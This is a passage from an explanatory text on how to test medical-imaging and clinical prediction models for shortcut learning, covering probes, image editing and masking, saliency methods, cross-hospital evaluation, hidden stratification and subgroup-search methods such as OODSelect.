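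A probe can detect a cue in a model's internal features even when the cue has no effect on the model's output. In an invented example, s is 1 if the real sign of disease is present and 0 if not, and c is 1 for a portable scanner and 0 for a fixed one. The model computes two internal features, s + c and s − c, and outputs their average, which is s. A probe that takes half the difference between the features gets c, so it identifies the scanner every time. Changing the scanner changes both features, but the changes cancel out in the average, so the output stays the same.

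In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The first network's training set had effusion almost only in women, and nearly all the patients without it were men. The second network's training set was balanced by sex. Probes could read the patient's sex from both networks about equally well, with an AUC of 0.924 for the first and 0.909 for the second. Yet the second network was much more accurate on its worst-performing group than the first was on its own, which suggests that the second relied far less on sex.

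A negative probe result is not conclusive either. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one software package, and most of these methods need only a model's features. On chest X-rays, linear probes detected sex but not race, while several other methods did flag race. The researchers infer that the features encode race in a less linear form.

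Cajas and colleagues' own control experiment weakens that inference. They ran the methods on artificial features that contained no shortcut, and three methods flagged one every time. A fourth did so when each case had 512 features. These four were among the five methods that most often flagged the clinical data. Requiring at least seven of the twelve methods to agree removed the false positives, but the methods often failed to reach that agreement for race. Cajas and colleagues also state that finding an attribute in the features does not imply that the model relies on it or that it causes harm.

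### Hospitals in pathology models

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) measures both how much models encode a suspected cue and how much that affects their answers. Pathology foundation models convert small patches of a tissue slide into features, and developers then train simple classifiers on those features for particular diagnoses. The study introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer, from 34 medical centres, and tested 20 foundation models on it.

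HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that, for most patches, the centre of origin could be recovered from the features of each of the 20 pathology foundation models. The benchmark's robustness index measures how far biology, rather than the centre, determines which patches lie close together in a model's feature space (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 and that none was fully robust.

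To see whether this affects diagnoses, Kömen and colleagues also measured how much the performance of classifiers built on the features dropped. In one case described in analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples. An earlier study of ten models by de Jong and colleagues, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced errors in cancer classification to the same cause. The misleading patches came from the same centre as the misclassified ones but belonged to a different class.

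*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training raised the index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Because the index describes the features, a higher value does not by itself prove that the diagnoses have improved, and developers still have to repeat the test of the final classifier.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

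The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue is to add or remove the cue in an input and compare the model's predictions before and after. At the invented Hospital A, an analyst could swap the scanner type in all 200 records and leave the sign of disease unchanged. All 200 predictions would change for the model that uses the scanner and none would change for the sign-only model, so ten records would be enough to tell the two apart.

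In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether gentian violet, an ink surgeons use to mark skin, affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images with 130 lesions in each. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the model's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so the model misclassified more harmless moles as melanoma. A clinic that marks suspicious moles before photographing them would get more false alarms from this classifier than one that photographs first.

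Counting the answers that change when ink is added is better than comparing only the scores with and without it. Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 of 100 harmless moles without ink and 67 with it. Twenty answers could have changed from benign to malignant and two from malignant to benign. If ink had no systematic effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 8,000 tests. If 15 answers had changed in each direction, specificity would have stayed the same even though the ink had changed 30 answers.

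Adding a suspected cue to some images and removing it from others gives stronger evidence than making only one of these edits. In the ISIC skin-lesion images, colour calibration charts appear beside benign lesions but never beside malignant ones. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have therefore inserted charts into malignant images and painted them out of benign ones. If adding a chart lowers the model's predicted probability of malignancy and removing one raises it, damage from the editing is an unlikely explanation. For models that answer exam questions about images, testers can similarly swap the image and leave the question unchanged.

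Protserov and colleagues studied models that show surgeons where it is safe to cut during gallbladder removal. Experienced surgeons mostly keep their instruments in the safe zone, so the position of an instrument predicts the label. To test whether the model used this cue, the researchers compared frames from surgical video instead of editing images. They chose 23 short clips in which the instruments moved but the background hardly did, and selected 50 pairs of frames from each. They then measured how much the model's predicted zones overlapped between the two frames in each pair.

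This comparison doesn't require correct answers, because it assumes only that the zones should stay in the same place. Some change is legitimate, however, because a moving instrument covers some tissue and exposes other tissue. The researchers also trained models on images with instruments pasted in random places, which broke the link between instrument and safe zone. The overlap rose by 4 percentage points on average and by 9 in the least consistent cases, so at least part of the original inconsistency probably came from reliance on the instruments.

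Surgeons also point the light at the area where they are working. To test whether the model used this cue, Protserov and colleagues made 50 versions of each image, with an artificial bright spot in different places. The results were worst when the spot was inside the predicted safe zone, where about 5% of the pixels the model had labelled dangerous could change to safe. Such errors could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

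An edited image may look unnatural, and the model may react to that instead of to the cue. A simple control is to make an equally large edit somewhere irrelevant, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did with random patches in the COVID-19 study. Using real ink on real skin or naturally occurring video frames avoids much of the problem. But some cues are hard to edit. Removing a patient's age from an X-ray, for example, would also mean changing the bones and the heart, and some of the features changed may be signs of the disease.

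### Hiding part of the image

Masking is cruder than editing but doesn't require a suspect. The analyst hides the region that a clinician would need for the diagnosis, or everything else, and measures how well the model still performs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and to five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion. They trained networks on five versions of the images:

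- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
- the rectangle alone

Blacking out a rectangle over the lungs hides their shape, which an exact cut-out would still show. When training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, whichever part the researchers hid. Networks trained with the whole rectangle blacked out had their lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia. Logistic regressions that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view had AUCs from 0.60 (for pneumonia) to 0.77. The rest of the image therefore contained information about the label beyond these three variables.

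A network trained without the lungs has to use something else, so these results show that the data contain a possible shortcut, but not that an ordinary model uses it. To check this, Sourget and colleagues tested the networks trained on full images on masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, the AUCs for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) were close to chance or below it.

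To check whether a person could make the same diagnoses, the researchers also showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images included 35 cases of disease with the lungs hidden, and the resident found only two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs. On another collection, ChestX-ray14, the AUCs of the networks trained without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. This fall is consistent with the networks having learned cues peculiar to PadChest, but doesn't prove it, because most networks trained on the lungs alone did little better on ChestX-ray14.

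Masked images also differ greatly from anything the network saw in training. A network trained on full images may fail on an image showing only the lungs just because it is unfamiliar. Its failure when only the lungs are visible is therefore weaker evidence than its success when they are hidden. A mask that follows the lung outline exactly can also hide relevant areas, since fluid collects around the edge of the lungs and the heart lies between them.

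Masking revealed no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

| Visible part of the eye image | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out exactly | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
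| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Networks trained on images that included the disc did better than networks trained on images without it, as expected. Sourget and colleagues then tested which property of the disc the networks used. Doctors look at the ratio between the disc and the cup, a hollow inside the disc. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. The researchers enlarged the visible circle in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. Even at the smallest enlargement, the AUC of the network trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0.

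This network apparently treated a larger circle as a sign of glaucoma. Disc size differs between populations, so such a model could misdiagnose people with naturally large or small discs. But enlarging the cut-out is not quite the same as enlarging the disc, and a network that sees the whole eye might not use disc size in this way. The experiment shows that a suspicious cue can be in the same region as the real sign, where masking cannot separate them.

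### Training models that encode the cue to different degrees

Age and race can't easily be edited or masked, and age may be a legitimate predictor. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore change how strongly the model encodes the attribute. They count an attribute as a shortcut if using it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

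Brown and colleagues trained a network to detect a disease and predict the patient's age using the same internal features. Training on the age task can push those features to contain more information about age, and reversing the sign of that task's updates pushes them to contain less. They tried 25 strengths for these updates, from strongly positive to strongly negative, with five random seeds for each, which gave 125 models.

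A linear probe, trained to predict age from each model's frozen features, measured how much the model encoded age. The probe's average error was 11.9 years for an ordinary effusion model, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

They measured fairness by fitting two curves that showed how the model's rates of true and false positives changed with age. The average steepness of the two curves, s, is 0 if neither rate rises or falls systematically. Over an age difference of Δ years, the rates change by a factor of roughly

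exp(s × Δ).

An s of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade. The final step is to check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

The researchers checked the test by removing patients from the training set to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. A negative correlation below means that stronger encoding goes with less fairness.

| Training set for effusion | Correlation across models | p |
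|---|---|---|
| Original, patients with effusion 3 years older on average | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased, patients with effusion 11 years older | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced for age | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The signs of a shortcut were clearest in the biased set and absent in the balanced one, as they should have been. The experiment also provides the best evidence that how well a model encodes a cue is a poor guide to how much it relies on it. Brown and colleagues selected models that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The error rates of those trained on balanced data differed by only 1.6% per decade of age on average, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

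The test was then applied to race, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. Models that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469). Some fairer models had just as high an AUC as the original, so improving fairness did not require a less accurate model.

For acne, by contrast, fairness did not clearly depend on how strongly the model encoded age (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older people. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training set may contain too few older patients. If so, removing age information from the model would not help, and the developers would do better to collect more images of older people.

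The acne result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut. Its correlation is close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, though the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold. Brown and colleagues also say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

The test also evaluates a training method, but a hospital has to judge a single trained model. D'Amour and colleagues found that two models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently in stress tests. The analyst needs the patients' attributes, the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of networks. If the reversed updates remove little of the information about age, the models will all encode age to a similar degree and the correlation will be unreliable.

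### Letting physicians read generated images

The tests of ink and age checked cues that researchers already suspected. To look for cues without naming them in advance, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images, which show how an input would have to look for the model to give a different answer. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, they examined classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it. They used a generative model to alter images of lesions, and dermatologists interpreted the differences.

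Physicians identify what has changed and judge whether it should matter. A darker, more irregular pigment pattern would be a good reason for a higher melanoma score, while a change in the surrounding skin might not be. The University of Washington's *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) reports that the classifiers used many features that dermatologists trust, such as pigmentation patterns, but sometimes relied on medically irrelevant ones. A pair of generated images can show what such a feature is, whereas a saliency map can only mark where it occurs.

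The generator can also mislead. If dark pigment and ink often appear together in its training images, it may add both, even if the classifier responds only to the pigment. It may also be unable to draw rare or very fine cues. It is therefore best to treat the physicians' observations as suspicions and test them by changing one feature at a time. Some newer tools make this easier. In RadEdit, an image generator described by Sourget and colleagues, the user specifies which area to edit and which to leave alone.

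### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are the quickest test to run, but also the easiest to overinterpret. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another kind, SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides them in many combinations, and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. The analyst then judges whether the highlighted areas make medical sense.

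Attribution maps work when the cue is a visible object. Sourget and colleagues' SHAP maps showed that an X-ray model used pacemakers as well as the heart to diagnose an enlarged heart. People with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, but a pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart. Anyone who saw the map would recognise the problem, even if they hadn't suspected it.

Other cues are much harder to recognise. On X-rays with the lungs hidden, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image, far from the heart, and nothing visible there explained why. A scanner can leave faint noise across the whole image, so no particular area stands out on a map. The same applies to race if its traces are spread throughout the image, and a clinician who can't see them in the original won't see them on the map.

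A map can also highlight the right region when the model is using the wrong feature of it. In the glaucoma images, SHAP marked the optic disc, which would have reassured most doctors, but it could not show whether the model was using the cup-to-disc ratio or just the disc's size. The maps also marked the edge of the photograph, which differed between the three cameras.

Achara and colleagues accept that looking at maps one by one is unreliable, particularly when people can't see the cue. Their method, OSCAR, compares maps statistically across a whole dataset. It needs the model under test, a second model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and a third that makes the diagnosis after training on data balanced for that attribute. The analyst divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by importance for each model, using the median rank over all test images.

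If the tested model and the sex model rank the regions alike, the tested model may be using sex. They might also agree because both respond to large organs or to the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore removes the part of the agreement that the balanced model can explain, using a partial correlation:

(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)).

T stands for the tested model, S for the sex model and B for the balanced model, and each r is the correlation between two rankings. Suppose the tested model's ranking correlates with the sex model's at 0.8, and both correlate with the balanced model's at 0.5. The partial correlation is then 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. If the correlation between the tested model's ranking and the sex model's were only 0.25, the partial correlation would be 0.

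On chest X-rays, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 for networks trained on data in which sex almost determined the diagnosis. As Achara and colleagues added more men with effusion and women without it, the correlations moved towards 0, even though probes could still predict sex from the features. OSCAR therefore tracked reliance better than the probes. Weakening the regions OSCAR had identified could also improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, which is more direct evidence that those regions mattered.

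The main results come from an extreme case, in which only 50 of 10,000 training images went against the link between sex and effusion. The significance test also shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions have similar values because the software enlarges each map from a coarser one. The test therefore probably underestimates how often agreement occurs by chance. As with the optic disc, two models may also use the same region for different reasons.

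OSCAR only partly resolves the objection to saliency maps. It can detect reliance on a cue that people can't see, but the analyst has to name that cue in advance and have a record of it for every patient. For unsuspected cues, Achara and colleagues point to an earlier method that groups similar maps together, which makes the model's recurring strategies easier to notice. Someone still has to work out what the maps in each group have in common.

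### Choosing a test

A hospital that buys a finished product can usually submit images and read the model's answers, but it may not have access to the features or the training data, so it is limited mainly to paired editing and masking. Developers can run all of the tests. They can start with counterfactual images or saliency maps to find suspected cues, then edit those cues one at a time.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
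|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's features and the recorded cue | The model encodes the cue | The encoded cue may not affect the answer, and a linear probe can miss complex traces |
| Paired editing | Inputs that differ only in the cue | How often the cue changes this model's answer | The edit may look unrealistic or alter real signs of disease |
| Masking | The outline of the relevant region | The model scores well without the region it should need | Masked images look unnatural, the mask's shape can give information away, and cues inside the region stay hidden |
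| Shortcut testing | The recorded attribute, the training data and dozens of new models | Fairness depends on how strongly models encode the attribute | It tests a training method rather than one model, and weak effects are hard to classify |
| Generated counterfactuals | An image generator and physicians | Cues that nobody had listed | The generator may change several features together or create unrealistic images |
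| Saliency map | Usually the model's internals, and some images | Which parts of an image affect the answer | It shows a place but not the property used there, and can miss cues spread across the image |
| OSCAR | The recorded attribute, aligned images and two more models | The model uses the same regions as a model that predicts the attribute | Two models can use one region for different reasons |

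## Testing at other hospitals and in subgroups of patients

Editing or masking a cue only works if someone suspects the cue or knows where to look. A test at another hospital can expose shortcuts that nobody thought of, because the equipment, patients and staff habits all differ at once. This also makes a low score there hard to explain. A high average score can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails.

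### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each neural network's AUC for detecting pneumonia in patients who were not in its training data.

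| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

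The network trained on both sources had an excellent AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital system it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from ranking patients from different hospitals against each other. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and only 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly rank a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, in about 73% of cases and tie them in about 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

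To benefit from such a rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were strong cues, but cropping them out would not have done much to hide the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

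A model for use at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

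To test whether the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every set and varied only the rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
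| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the two sources they were trained on. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers deliberately changed nothing else. The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced training sets led to a lower AUC there than the balanced one, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the published significance tests don't compare the Indiana scores with one another.

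The network trained on all the pooled data had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, at 0.815, which was similar to its AUC within Mount Sinai. Its AUC fell from 0.931 because in Indiana it couldn't gain from ranking one hospital's patients above another's, so the fall doesn't mean that it detected pneumonia less well there.

### Schizophrenia trials

Models that use clinical records instead of images can also fail on new patients, even when nobody can identify a spurious cue. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Its models used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment, to predict whether a patient would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. The study measured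 performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

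The models scored 72% on patients they had already seen, 60% on held-out patients from the same trial, and 54% on patients from another trial, which is little better than guessing. The claim in the paper's summary that the models worked within a trial is therefore true only if we count the 72%. Twelve of the eighteen points lost were due to ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation was enough to reveal.

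This happened even though the same company had funded all five trials, which measured symptoms on the same scale. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much, since one trial enrolled teenagers, another older adults and another people in their first episode. The trials may also have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, the outcome may depend on how a trial recruits and treats its patients. These are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on only one trial can't learn their effect.

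### Why the score changed

A drop in performance at a new hospital does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The hospital may have a different case mix, meaning the kinds of patients it sees. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe pneumonias and 60% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe and 70.5% at one where 30% are severe, although it processes every image in the same way. Wrong labels can also lower measured performance. If a model is right about 90% of patients, and a hospital has recorded the wrong diagnosis for a random 10%, the model's measured accuracy there is 82%. Blurred or low-resolution images can also hide real signs of disease.

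The pneumonia study had at least two of these differences. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. The ordinary comparisons between hospitals therefore can't isolate the effect of a shortcut. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates could, because it drew all five sets from the same two sources.

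A model that scores as well at a new hospital may still rely on a shortcut, because the new hospital may share the cue. Zech and colleagues warn that models relying on common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical value. Easier cases or cleaner labels at the new hospital can also offset the drop in score that a shortcut causes, and a small test may be too imprecise to detect the drop.

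Further checks can help to separate the explanations. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, checked whether case mix explained the drop in their COVID-19 models.

| Possible cause of a drop | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Compare patients of similar age and severity at both hospitals | The gap mostly disappears |
| Labelling | Have the same clinicians relabel a random sample from each hospital without seeing the model's answers | The gap mostly disappears with the new labels |
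| Image quality | Lower the resolution or contrast of the home images to match the new ones | The home score falls by a similar amount |
| A spurious cue | At both hospitals, score the cases where the cue agrees with the label separately from those where it conflicts, then edit the cue | Errors are concentrated in the conflicting cases, and editing the cue changes the answers |

Like matching, the check for a spurious cue can work using only one hospital's records. In Hospital A's records, the invented scanner model is right about every patient whose scanner agrees with the diagnosis and wrong about all 20 whose scanner conflicts with it. The sign-only model is 80% accurate in both groups.

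These checks can interfere with one another. Sicker patients are more likely to have a portable scan, so comparing patients of equal severity also weakens the link between scanner and disease. If the gap then disappears, the scanner could still be the cause. Editing the cue, where possible, is the best way to find out whether it is.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that large mental health systems could instead test a model on later patients from the same system and use it only there. This avoids many of the differences between sites, but they acknowledge that such a model may fail on a different population. This approach would also leave in place any shortcut that keeps working because of the system's own routines.

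### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that good average performance can hide a dangerous failure. They used the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used to examine a network that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

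| X-rays | AUC for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The network's pneumothorax diagnoses were correct in 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without one. Patients without drains need the diagnosis more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and doctors already know about the pneumothorax in patients with drains.

Sensitivity shows the arithmetic more simply. In an invented test set, 80% of the patients with pneumothorax have a drain. The model detects 95% of these and 50% of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is

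0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

An emergency department that bought the model because of its 86% sensitivity would find that it missed half of the positive cases among newly arrived patients. If the test set had 200 positive cases, only 40 of them would have no drain, and the 95% confidence interval around the 50% sensitivity for those cases would run from about 35% to 65%. To measure sensitivity in this group as precisely as in the full set, the developers would need many more untreated cases.

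Testing a pneumothorax detector at other hospitals might not reveal whether it relies on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs. The remedy is to test a model on patients at the point in their care where it will be used, which for a pneumothorax detector means using X-rays taken before treatment.

The difference between the two groups does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. A collapsed lung may be harder to see in some of the patients without a drain, or their labels may be less accurate. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some evidence from a related problem. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, and the share of patients with drains also differed by sex. The difference in AUC between men and women was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after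 the researchers balanced the data for drains (p > 0.1). They attribute a large part of the gap to the drains, although a non-significant result doesn't show that the gap disappeared.

Comparisons between demographic groups generally need to balance case mix, so that differences in case mix aren't mistaken for bias. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this by drawing the same mix of findings and labels for every group.

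Hidden stratification can also occur without any spurious cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined the Adelaide hip-fracture model, which had done well in Badgeley and colleagues' matching test. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Both subgroups were small, and subtle fractures are hard to see.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

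Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Clinicians can list the relevant subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. This is thorough but slow, and misses any subtype that nobody listed. A clinician can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. However, the clinician may overlook a rare but dangerous pattern.

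The remaining option is to let software propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all the test cases with a given label and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group those with similar internal features in the network. They tried two to five clusters and looked for large clusters with very different error rates. A clinician would then examine the cases in each cluster to find what they had in common.

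Clustering worked well for pneumothorax, where drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The model was much better at recognising abnormal images that contained metal implants (AUC 0.98) than those that showed degenerative joint disease (0.76), but the clusters barely separated either group from the rest.

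*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clusters based on a network's features may not reveal failures caused by how staff acquired an image, because training encourages the network to discard variables irrelevant to its task. This limitation is probably not absolute, since many of the networks in earlier sections encoded the scanner, the hospital or the year. But a network can still fail on blurred images without grouping them together. Methods that flag unusual inputs don't fully solve this problem, because they detect extreme outliers better than slight changes in acquisition.

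### Accuracy on the line

Developers often have to choose among many versions of a model before they have any external data. They usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. Research on general image collections seemed to support this practice. Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models on held-out data against their accuracy on external data, and the points lay close to a rising line. Nearly all the models did worse on external data, but those that did best on the held-out data also tended to do best on the external data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line".

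The line is straight only after converting accuracies to the probit scale, which expresses each accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that uses a spurious cue to gain accuracy on data from its original source should lose accuracy on data from other sources.

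That inference is doubtful even when the correlation holds. If all the models rely equally on a spurious cue and differ only in how well they detect the real sign, the better ones will still do better everywhere. The correlation shows whether the models' ranking carries over to the new data, but not how many patients the best model gets wrong.

Models that are more accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training data are sometimes less accurate at other hospitals. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from several hospitals on which models have to detect tumours. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models,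 and they produced 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to use different features. For most of the ten networks, accuracy at other hospitals rose at first, then fell as accuracy at the training hospitals kept rising.

Earlier studies could have missed this inverse pattern because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared. These models had similar home accuracy but widely varying external accuracy, which is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets. In these cases, a developer who always keeps the version with the best home score would miss the best external model.

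Wrong labels may make the problem worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to recognise objects on satellite images, after making the region of the world correlate with the type of object. With correct labels, home and external accuracy rose together despite the spurious cue. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and trained the models until they had memorised all of them, models with higher home accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. Among models that had not memorised the whole training set, the correlation between the two accuracies stayed positive but was weaker. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data improved home accuracy and lowered external accuracy. Few medical datasets have so many wrong labels, but labels extracted from radiology reports do contain errors, and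 stopping training before a model memorises them is a simple precaution.

### OODSelect

Even where the line holds on average, it may fail for a large group of patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find such groups without any information about the patients. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning data from a source other than the training data. The method has five steps:

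1. Train many different models on the home data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out home cases.
3. Run every model on every external case, and record a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
4. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for S external cases on which the models with higher home accuracy have lower accuracy.
5. Check the selected cases with models that played no part in the search.

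There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each case j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ(S − Σs_j)².

The first term is the correlation across models. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an X-ray had any abnormal finding. They tested the models on 71,433 external X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which come from a single institution. The correlation between the models' home and external accuracy was 0.86 on all the external X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

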